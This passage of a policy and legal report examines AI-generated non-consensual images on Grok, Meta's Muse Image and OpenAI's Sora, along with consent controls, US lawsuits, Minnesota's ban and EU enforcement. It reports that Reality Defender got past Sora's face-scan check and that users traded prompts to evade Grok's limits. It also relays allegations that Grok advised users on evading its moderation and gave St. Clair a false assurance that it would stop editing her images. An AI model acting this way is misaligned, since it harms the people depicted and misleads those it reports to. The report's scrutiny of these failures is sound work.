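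The company therefore needs people to review the alarms before it calls the police. But reviewers sometimes clear dangerous users or flag harmless ones, and if Doe's account is accurate, one reviewer restored her stalker's access. Reviewers must also read intimate conversations, most of them written by people who have done nothing wrong. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would be a loss for people in distress and leave the system less to detect.

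Some of this burden is avoidable. A report from a named victim, with the user's email address and copies of what he has sent, is much stronger evidence than an automated flag. Companies receive far fewer such reports than they have users, so they could investigate each one properly. Investigating reports wouldn't have found Zhou, whose ex-girlfriend apparently didn't know what he was telling ChatGPT, but it might have protected Doe two months before the arrest.

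### Conversations made public

Chatbot conversations can also reach strangers without anyone intending harassment. In 2025, the Meta AI app's Discover feed displayed people's conversations with the chatbot publicly, and search engines listed ChatGPT and Grok conversations that users had shared. These incidents bear on harassment only indirectly, because they exposed users' own conversations. The user, who may have written about an illness, a debt or an affair, usually had the most to lose. But people also tell chatbots about their partners and colleagues, who could be exposed without ever having used the product.

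A sharing feature is more dangerous when the user wants an audience. Doe's ex-boyfriend had a web link to a ChatGPT report with her full name in its title. If a search engine had listed that page, a prospective employer who looked her up could have found her "integrity" score.

Companies can keep shared conversations out of search results by default with little inconvenience to ordinary users, who can still send a link to a friend. They can also disable a link when someone named on the page complains. Neither measure would have helped Doe much, because the man stalking her sent the reports directly to the people he wanted to read them.

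## Whether the person depicted can refuse in advance

Since a photo doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to an edit, the most direct remedy is to ask that person. The table lists several ways companies can do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Control | Who must act | Who stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | The company, then the person depicted, who has to complain | Everyone until the image exists, and anyone the company can't identify or contact |
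| Blocking the AI's account | The person depicted | People with no account, and people whose photos somebody else posted |
| A setting against edits | Whoever posts the photo | The same people, and everyone who doesn't find the setting |
| Permission required by default | The person who wants the edit | People in photos that somebody else posted, if the company asks only the poster |
| Verified permission to use a likeness | The person who agrees to appear, who has to prove their identity | People the system fails to recognise, and people whom an impostor signs up |

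Notices, blocks and settings leave most of the work to the person who might be harmed, while permission rules shift it to the person who wants the picture. But most of these controls are tied to an account or a post, so if a boy posts a classmate's photo, he controls whether it can be edited. Only verified permission is tied to the person depicted, and it protects someone without an account only if the company refuses to depict anyone who hasn't agreed.

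Notifying people after an image is made can't prevent it, but it would tell them about images they might otherwise never discover. Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'* reports that X's December 2025 editing button neither asked for permission nor notified the original poster of an edit, and that several photographers said they would stop uploading pictures to X.

### What X offered

When the editing button appeared, X had no setting to stop it. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) suggested posting a GIF animation instead of a still image, because the button didn't appear on GIFs. Another idea was to block Grok's account, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

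In January 2026, 35 attorneys general, the chief law officers of American states and territories, wrote to xAI demanding that X users have control over whether Grok could edit their content. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) dates the letter to 23 January. At a minimum, the attorneys general wanted users to be able to easily stop the @Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their images at someone else's request, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026).

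The attorneys general wanted this control in addition to refusals. They demanded that Grok stop producing non-consensual intimate images, including bikini pictures, and that xAI remove the existing ones and act against the users who made them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* acknowledges that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the volume of these images, but the group wanted assurance that the measures would last.

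Their demand covered text as well as pictures. Meeting it would have let Will Stancil keep Grok's replies out of his own threads in July 2025, but users could still have asked for the same descriptions of rape elsewhere on X.

X later added a narrower control. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026) reports that users of X's iPhone app noticed a new, unannounced toggle in the menu for uploading images and videos. Editing stays allowed unless the person posting the photo turns the toggle on during the upload, according to Social Media Today. Since the toggle is in the upload menu, it presumably does nothing for photos already on X.

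The toggle also covers only requests that tag @Grok, according to small print noted in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* (Weatherbed, 2026). Anyone could still save the photo and give it to Grok directly. X doesn't appear to have offered a broader control since then, and no published test shows how reliably this one works.

Whether the toggle is on by default probably matters more than the loopholes, because few people turn on optional protections, as Instagram found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of abusive edits start with a tag under someone's post, and that a third of the abusers who are blocked find another way, as in Twitter's test of limited replies. If 10% of potential victims turned the toggle on, it would prevent about 5% of the abuse. If X turned it on for everyone and 90% left it on, it would prevent 48%. The 5% may be too low, since people who have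 already been harassed are more likely to look for such a setting. But people who first learn of the risk from a fake picture of themselves would turn it on too late to prevent that picture.

### Meta's three-day opt-out

In July 2026, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. People were included unless they opted out, and Meta didn't notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

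Bradbury (2026), in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you*, explains that to opt out, users had to open a menu called "Sharing and reuse" and turn off separate toggles for posts and reels. Opting out had no effect on images that people had already made. Kanchwala (2026), in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*, reports that some users said the toggle turned itself back on. Bradbury thought that only making the whole account private came close to full protection, but that is a serious sacrifice for anyone who relies on a public account for work.

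Meta defended the tool by saying it had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. These may have worked well, since an earlier Meta model had refused every request in the Reuters test. But the critics objected to more than sexual images. CAA, a talent agency, wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness for any purpose. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, advised all Instagram users to opt out.

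Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launch, and conceded in an update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the right thing to do", according to AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). The episode shows that many people won't accept having to opt out of the use of their faces, even with filters in place. It is little evidence of how much abuse the feature caused, because nobody has published a count.

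YouTube has used permission in a much more limited way. According to Scientific American, its Dream Track project offers AI copies of several singers' voices, including Demi Lovato's and John Legend's, for use in soundtracks. A company can easily arrange permission with a few famous singers, but that doesn't help the much larger number of people who want to be left out.

### Sora's permission system

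OpenAI's Sora app, which launched on 30 September 2025 for making and sharing AI videos, had the most ambitious system. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it was meant to block videos of real people who had not opted in. To opt in, users recorded themselves to create a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". They then chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could also set conditions, such as never appearing in violent or political content, according to OpenAI's *Characters*.

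The person depicted kept some control after giving permission. Sora notified users when someone used their cameo and let them delete the video, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They could also withdraw access at any time. OpenAI eventually let them see and delete other people's unpublished drafts that used their cameo, and the makers of those drafts couldn't download them. This partly addressed abuse that nobody else sees, although a user could presumably still have recorded the screen.

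#### What went wrong

In October 2025, the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos although he hadn't opted in. OpenAI responded by strengthening its guardrails against copying a person's voice and likeness without express consent, and promised to deal "expeditiously" with complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The model could presumably depict Cranston without a cameo because it had learned his appearance and voice in training. The opt-in rule was part of the product's design, but enforcing it depended on filters that could recognise him.

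An impostor could also create a cameo of someone else. Sora used a face scan to prevent this, but TIME reports that Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, got past it within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with everyone they tried to impersonate. OpenAI replied that they had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" to do it. Reality Defender's chief executive said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools, though the company has a commercial interest in showing that such checks fail. A stalker might well try this, and a former partner often has plenty of video to use.

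Real permission also turned out to be too broad. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, let everyone use her cameo and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. His profile consisted entirely of videos of pregnant women, and she recognised it as fetish content. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from the enormous range of fetishes.

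OpenAI's own tests don't contradict this. Sora's filters blocked 98.4% of the sexual videos that used someone's likeness and allowed 97.6% of the harmless ones. Almost any such filter would classify a video of a pregnant woman as harmless. By March 2026, OpenAI offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. That setting might have stopped the video of Notopoulos, because it restricted changes to her body whether or not they looked sexual. She could also have limited her cameo to people she knew, but she would have lost the audience she was curious about.

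#### The dead and the famous

Sora treated dead public figures differently from living ones. At launch, users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X without anyone's consent, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Bernice King complained about videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI paused the use of his likeness after what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to Fortune (2025).

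OpenAI still thought there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, so instead of extending the opt-in rule to all of them, it let estates and authorised representatives ask for a person's exclusion. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, criticises OpenAI for acting only after complaints, which leaves individuals and estates to search for misuse and request its removal. A famous family with lawyers can manage that, but other grieving relatives would find it much harder.

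#### The end of Sora

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI relaxed its ban on uploading photos of real people. Users could make videos from pictures of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to characters. But it was now relying on the user's word, and someone without an account could not object beforehand.

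The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the developer interface. The previous November, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora, partly because of deepfakes, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. The closure therefore isn't evidence that the permission system had failed, but the most developed example of such a system lasted less than seven months, and OpenAI never published figures on how much abuse it prevented.

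### Copies of a photo

The simplest objection to giving people control over their posts is that anyone can copy a photo. As Roboin pointed out, a viewer can download it or take a screenshot, then load it into Grok or another AI tool. A company could attach a "do not edit" label to the file, but a screenshot usually wouldn't include the label, and other companies would have to agree to respect it.

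This objection is decisive when the abuser is determined. Joshua Stilman would have needed at most a few extra steps to get around a setting on his victim's posts. But the objection is much weaker for people who tagged Grok on a whim. Bouchaud found that most mentions of Grok appeared under somebody else's post. A protective default would have stopped edits there without having to track every copy. It would also have kept Grok's picture out of the victim's own thread, even if some users had made one elsewhere.

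### Who has to hand over their face

To protect a person instead of a single post, a company has to recognise her in photos that other people upload. It could keep a register of people who have refused, store a numerical template of each person's face, and compare every uploaded photo with those templates. People who registered would have to give biometric data to a company they might not trust, and they couldn't change their faces if the data leaked. The company would also have to scan the faces of everyone else in the uploaded photos.

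A large register would also make many mistakes. If ten million people registered and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, each uploaded face would produce about ten false matches on average. The system would then block almost every photo of a person. The company could require closer matches, but the system would then miss more of the people it was supposed to protect, especially in old or blurred pictures.

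Requiring permission by default avoids most of these problems. The system only has to detect that a photo shows a real person, which classifiers do well, and can then refuse the edit unless someone proves they have permission. People who have never heard of the product are protected without doing anything, and only those who want to appear in AI images have to provide a face scan.

Checking permission is also easier than searching a register. If a user wants to edit a photo of himself, the company can compare it with one live selfie and then delete both face templates. At the same hypothetical error rate, this check would wrongly accept a stranger's photo about once in a million attempts. A friend in the picture could confirm permission through a link, without opening an account. A deepfake could still fool the check, as Reality Defender showed, but the abuser would have to impersonate a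 particular person convincingly instead of typing one line.

Requiring permission would burden ordinary users, who would need everyone's approval to brighten a group photo. OpenAI's decision to accept attestations suggests it found its original ban too restrictive. Requiring permission only for edits that change someone's body or clothing or put them in a new scene would reduce the burden, but a model or filter would then have to recognise those edits.

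### News and satire

Permission rules also give powerful people a veto over how others depict them. Sora's rules allowed a satirist to mock John F. Kennedy but not a living president who hadn't created a character. A documentary maker would need a living dictator's consent to reconstruct his crimes.

In the United States, a law imposing a permission rule would face constitutional problems. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains that courts generally apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Exceptions include obscenity, defamation and fraud, but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that falsity alone isn't enough to remove speech from constitutional protection. These limits apply to governments, so a company may adopt the rule voluntarily. If all the large companies did, though, satirists would have fewer tools even without a law.

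Exempting public figures would protect most political satire, but someone would have to decide who counts as public, and a woman whose post went viral yesterday might lose her protection just when strangers started to target her. A complete exemption would also leave unprotected the women in politics whom Shultz and colleagues found on deepfake sites. A better rule would let people depict politicians without permission in most scenes, but never in sexual ones. A cartoonist could still show a minister asleep at her desk or drowning in paperwork, and would lose very little by being unable to show her naked.

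## Who answers for each layer: the arguments and the American lawsuits

When a man uses an AI system to turn a colleague's photo into a fake nude, he chooses the victim and a company's system makes the picture. Another company may publish it, and an app store may have supplied the tool. People disagree about which of them should answer for the harm, and American courts have not yet settled the question.

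### Three views of responsibility

X has consistently treated the user as the wrongdoer. On 3 January 2026 Musk said people who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to AI Forensics. This equates a prompt with an upload and implies that Grok is a neutral tool. xAI's terms of service also make users the owners of Grok's output and responsible for it. In November xAI added that people who try to create such material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law", according to Dupré. It had filed at least three federal lawsuits against users by late November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) notes that the company was itself being sued over the same problem at the time.

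This view is partly right. The user picks the woman, usually knows that she hasn't agreed, and often wants to humiliate her, while the company knows none of this about a particular request. But punishing users one at a time is slow. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) gives xAI's own figures for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (the US clearing house for CSAM) and at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though the ratio should improve as investigations finish, and one offender can account for many reports. Punishing users also depends on the company giving the police enough information to find them. The clearing house has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless, according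 to Dupré.

Salvaggio rejects the comparison with uploading because the user contributes a sentence, while the company shapes the result at every layer from the training data to the output filter. He gives the example of Grok, which in 2025 started bringing up "white genocide" in answers on almost any topic. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt. If one edit can change the answers everyone gets, the company has a lot of control. Salvaggio adds that Photoshop doesn't publish what people make with it, whereas Grok posted its pictures on X. He therefore holds the company responsible as both designer and publisher.

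Salvaggio accepts that companies have less control over individual responses than over the range of possible ones. His argument is therefore strongest for predictable requests, such as "put her in a bikini", and weaker for the veiled descriptions that Grok's users later worked out. It also doesn't excuse the user, since the company and the user can both be responsible for the same picture.

AI Forensics wants the model's maker and the platform to share responsibility, and gives four grounds for imposing duties on them:

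- Users didn't have to get around any safeguard, so the misuse was foreseeable.
- Grok had live access to the internet, which makes it easier to target people in the news.
- X could put a picture in front of more than 500 million users with one click.
- xAI and X had the same owner, so they could coordinate and already did.

Foreseeable misuse is the most persuasive ground and would apply to any company. Internet access matters less, because most of Grok's victims were ordinary people whose photos were already in the thread. The remaining two grounds describe Grok's position on X and would not apply to a company that sells its model to an unrelated buyer. In Grok's case, Salvaggio and AI Forensics blame the same corporate group. Their views differ in practice only when the model and the platform have different owners.

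### One owner, a rented model and open weights

Four questions help assign responsibility: who could have prevented the harm, who could have foreseen it, who knew about it, and who gained from it.

| Arrangement | Control | Foreseeability | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the model and the platform | The company, at nearly every layer | High once simple requests succeed | The company has the request, the photo, the post and the complaints | The company, through subscriptions and traffic |
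| A company rents its model to another company's app | The model's maker controls training and filters; the app controls invocation and visibility | Depends on what the app is for | The maker can see requests; the app knows its users | Both |
| Anyone can run an open-weight model | The developer until release, then whoever runs it | High if the model undresses people on request | Mostly the person running it | The site operator, if there is one |

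Grok on X is the easiest case. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief in a case over the state's nudification ban, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a declaration in which xAI acknowledged that it can selectively switch off the relevant editing features. The company also received the complaints and sold the subscriptions that users needed once the features were behind a paywall. According to the same brief, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims. That reserve shows what the company expected by mid-2026, but it doesn't show what the company foresaw the previous December.

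When a company licenses its model to other companies, control over its use is split between them. In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), three teenagers from Tennessee allege that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, often abroad, whose customers used it to make CSAM. They call this an attempt to "outsource the liability". In the filing for its stock market listing, which Minnesota quotes, SpaceX warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. This is a weak excuse if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company then processes every request and could check each one, though it would be a better excuse for what happens to a picture after the app delivers it.

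It seems fairest to divide responsibility by layer. The model's maker should answer for pictures that a competent filter would have blocked, and for continuing to supply an app that it knows people use mainly to undress others in photos. The app's owner should answer for who can use the model and who sees the results, and an owner who advertises undressing can't shift the blame to the maker because the model produced the pictures.

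A developer that releases a model with open weights loses control of it and can answer only for what it did before release. If the model undresses people on a plain request, the developer could foresee that people would use it that way. A developer that filtered its training data and suppressed nudity, as Black Forest Labs says it does, has a better defence if someone else later retrains the model. After release, the operator of a nudification site is in much the same position as xAI, because the operator chooses the model, designs the page and takes the money. When a user runs the model on their own computer, nobody else has any control over it, so the view that the user is the wrongdoer is almost entirely right.

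### The app stores

In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Advocacy groups sent similar letters. The demand implies that a store is responsible for apps it keeps offering after learning of the abuse.

After the letters, neither company could plausibly claim ignorance. Both usually take a commission on subscriptions that people buy inside apps, so X's paywall may have earned them money. But an app store's power is crude, because removing an app affects everybody, including people who only read posts, and leaves the website running. X evidently stayed in Apple's store, since users later found the new control over Grok's edits in X's iPhone app.

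Victims would probably have trouble suing an app store. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google falsely advertised its store as safe while carrying fraudulent investment apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. For now, the threat of removal is a more realistic tool at this layer than suing for damages.

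### Whether Section 230 covers an AI's own output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is a large part of why Americans rarely win damages from social media companies over what users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. A company that helped create or develop the information, even in part, can't claim that protection. Whether the law protects xAI therefore depends on who created the pictures.

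The plaintiffs all argue that Grok created the images. The Tennessee teenagers say that an image model starts from visual static and refines it step by step, and that the user directs none of these steps after writing the prompt, so the result is "the model's own creation". In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city adds that Grok produces sexualised pictures from very limited prompts, so most of the detail must come from the model. Ashley St. Clair, whose suit is described below, makes the same argument, according to The Verge.

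xAI could reply that the prompt is information from the user and that Grok merely carries it out. Courts have often protected websites that offered neutral tools, but not those that contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In a nudified photo, the unlawful part is the invented body, and the model supplies that. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. Still, Salvaggio calls the issue unsettled, noting that some people want to extend the protection to generative AI while the framers of the law disagree. The reported rulings in the Grok suits have dealt with where to hold the cases, whether plaintiffs may stay anonymous and whether to grant urgent orders. None of them answers this question.

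A plaintiff can also avoid the question of who created the content by suing over the product's features. In March 2026, a Minnesota state court let the state's case against TikTok proceed (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). The judge reasoned that the state was suing over "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", not over particular content. A similar claim against X could cover public replies and tagging under strangers' photos even if a court decided that users had created the pictures. But the TikTok ruling only allows the case to continue, and it doesn't bind courts in other states.

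### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. It also covers certain threats to publish one. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to offer a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

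The Act therefore makes the person who publishes the image criminally responsible and requires the platform to remove it. It does not require developers to make their models refuse such requests, and someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private commits no crime under the Act.

Enforcement is more visible against individuals, such as James Strahler, who published AI forgeries, than against platforms. The removal duty began four months after the flood of images on X. Had it been in force then, it might have helped some victims, because almost 30% of the sexualised images of children found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

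The Act's 48-hour deadline would have done little for other victims. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a woman who says that a bikini picture Grok made of her stayed up for three days while she missed work trying to get it removed. The deadline would have saved her about a day, if the Act covered the picture at all. Indicator questions whether bikini edits qualify.

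### What the lawsuits blame

The main suits combine complaints about the product's design with complaints about missing safeguards. Everything in the table is an allegation.

| Suit | Design choices blamed | Missing safeguards blamed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, January 2026 | A product unreasonably dangerous as designed | Nothing stopped new edits after she complained | Product liability, negligence, public nuisance |
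| Tennessee teenagers, March 2026 | Sexual "spicy" content; licensing to other apps | Checks on training data, prompts and outputs | Child-pornography and trafficking law, product liability |
| Baltimore, March 2026 | The edit button, public replies, "Spicy" mode, the paywall | Effective safeguards and age checks | City consumer protection law |
| Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | "Spicy" mode, the paywall | Industry-standard safeguards; prompt repairs | State consumer protection law |

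In product liability law, a missing filter can itself be a design defect, so a plaintiff doesn't have to choose between blaming the product's design and blaming the model's failure to refuse. The suits can therefore succeed without a court deciding which layer did more harm.

#### Ashley St. Clair

St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, alleges that Grok generated images of her in sexually explicit poses and one of her as a child in a string bikini, according to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. She says she alerted xAI and that Grok replied that it would not alter her images again without her explicit consent, but that explicit pictures kept appearing. Her claims include defective design, manufacturing and marketing, negligence, and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in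 New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

The strongest part of her case concerns what the company knew, because it no longer has to guess whether a named woman consents after she has complained. Grok's assurance that it would stop proves less, since a chatbot can produce such a statement even if nobody has built a way to carry it out. If her account is accurate, the product had no working way to make Grok stop.

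xAI answered by suing her in Texas. It argued that its terms of service obliged her to bring any dispute to the courts there, as CNN reported. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never heard of a defendant suing someone for announcing a lawsuit. Musk said at the time that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, which doesn't answer a complaint about a child in a bikini.

In January a federal judge in New York denied St. Clair an immediate order but told xAI to explain why the court shouldn't grant one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). In July a judge there refused to pause the transfer of a case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). The July report doesn't name the plaintiff, but the details match St. Clair's case.

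A federal judge in California refused xAI's request to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July a judge in California let a group of women keep their names secret from the public because they reasonably feared retaliation.

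#### The Tennessee teenagers

The teenagers' complaint comes closest to blaming the model alone. It alleges that nearly all other AI companies adopted what it calls industry-standard guardrails, from filtered training data to checks on finished images, and that xAI chose not to. Abusers used yearbook and homecoming photos of one of the girls, according to Dupré, so limits on tagging Grok under posts wouldn't have protected her.

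The complaint also makes the broader claim that a model able to make sexualised images of adults can't be prevented from making them of children. This is too strong if it means that filters don't work, although even a good filter misses some images. If a court accepted the claim in full, a model that allowed sexual images of adults would be defective however good its filters were.

The teenagers accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing child pornography, the strongest legal form of Salvaggio's view. By July their case had five child plaintiffs, according to Minnesota's brief. Two Arkansas families and a British member of Parliament had also sued. Another proposed class action concerns the training layer, alleging that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

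#### Baltimore

Baltimore's complaint is the clearest attack on the product's design. The city calls the edit button a "key driver" of the spread of non-consensual images and contrasts Grok's public replies with tools that show a picture only to the person who asked. It wants the court to order changes to the platform's design as well as penalties. But the city also blames weak safeguards, and it dates the surge to the release of a new model, Grok 4.1, in mid-November 2025. The published counts don't go back far enough to confirm this. If the date is right, a more capable model started the growth before the button existed.

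Baltimore argues that X and xAI deceived consumers because their rules banned non-consensual nudity and the sexualisation of children while Grok was producing both. Under its ordinance, the city doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Some of its evidence looks weak, however. The complaint quotes a promise that "Spicy" mode doesn't accept photos of real people, but that promise comes from a web page outside xAI's main sites, so the company may deny having written it.

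Deception is also an odd basis for a claim about this kind of harm, because a company that made no promises could do the same harm without deceiving anyone. Baltimore partly avoids the problem by separately alleging unfair practices, arguing that people can't reasonably avoid being put into Grok's pictures.

#### Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was falling behind, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It cites a system prompt instructing Grok to "assume good intent". It also alleges that the paywall merely made the abuse profitable, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts to get around Grok's limits. According to The Record, the suits allege that Grok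 advised users on how to evade its moderation.

The two states rely on consumer protection law, and Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public in January about how well they had restricted edits of real people. This claim is easier to prove than a product defect, because the statements are public and outsiders tested Grok within days. But it is a poor fit for a victim who has never used X, since she was not its customer and may never have read its promises. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and the money would go to the state.

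SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. It said it suspends accounts, notifies the police and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". This addresses only the claim that the company was slow to make fixes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into similar allegations in January. The Record still described it as an investigation in November and mentioned no lawsuit.

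### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota went further than any of these suits by banning the tool itself. The ban passed the legislature with one dissenting vote and took effect on 1 August 2026. Companies may not let people use AI to add an intimate body part to a picture of an identifiable person if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable viewer to believe that the body is that person's. Each violation can cost $500,000. xAI complained that 100,000 images would mean a fine of $50 billion.

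Minnesota argues that remedies after the fact come too late, and its brief compares removing published images to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. One man had made fake nudes of three women who testified and of dozens of others, and the women had no idea where the pictures had gone. According to testimony the state cites, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, so laws against users often can't be enforced.

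xAI says the ban covers harmless images of shirtless men and people in swimwear, and gives the example of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The state's answer on swimwear is revealing. It says the law doesn't reach a swimmer photographed in a Speedo but does reach a clothed person whom AI has put in one. On that reading, Minnesota protects women from many of the bikini edits that federal law probably misses. But the same reading makes xAI's complaint about satire more plausible. The state replies that nobody would mistake satire for fact, and that people can still make such pictures with ordinary editing software. A viewer could know that the governors never wrestled and still think the bare chest looked real, so the reply doesn't fully work.

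xAI also objects that the ban has no exception for consent. The state's answer, that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, is convincing. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) has little sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps but still considers the law too broad. The US Justice Department backed xAI, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports.

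Both sides' arguments could cause problems in the other lawsuits. Minnesota argues that Grok only helps users create their own content, in order to show that the ban regulates a product and not speech. It supports this with a sentence from *Dyroff*, a 2019 appeals decision that gave a website Section 230 protection. Victims suing for damages need the opposite conclusion, that the pictures are Grok's. For xAI, the more it presents the pictures as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue under Section 230 that they are somebody else's information.

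Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), his main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it didn't fear irreparable harm. Klasfeld also quotes him calling the choice to target the tool "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". But he described the constitutional questions as complex and left them for later. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI filed notice of appeal and the state has asked the court to dismiss the case.

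xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines. If it did, comparing reports of abuse there with those in neighbouring states would show how much a company prevents by removing a capability altogether, and how many people simply go to another tool.

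## What regulators outside the United States require of each layer

The European Union and the United Kingdom regulate both the tools that make images, as Minnesota's ban does, and the images people publish, as the Take It Down Act does. They also require platforms to assess the risks of new features. Those duties already applied when X launched Grok's editing button in December 2025. Almost a year later, neither the EU nor the UK had announced a decision on whether X broke them.

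### The Digital Services Act and X

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for instance by changing how a feature works. The risks include gender-based violence as well as illegal content, so X has to consider how an image feature affects women even if many of the pictures it produces are lawful.

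The DSA therefore covers the layers that advocates of product design care about most: who can call up Grok, who sees its replies and what X's algorithms recommend. It doesn't prescribe particular settings, so X could have reduced the risk by letting only the original poster request edits, keeping Grok's replies private or installing an effective filter.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. On 26 January 2026, it opened a case on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026) adds that these functions include image generation and editing, and that the case covers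 whether X assessed the risks before deploying them.

X had announced its ban on revealing edits less than two weeks earlier. An official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced by X's measures, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. A better filter wouldn't have ended the matter, because a company that skips a risk assessment breaks the law even if it later fixes the product.

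The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to IT-Online, including some about the antisemitic posts of that summer. Those questions evidently didn't lead X to make the editing button safe.

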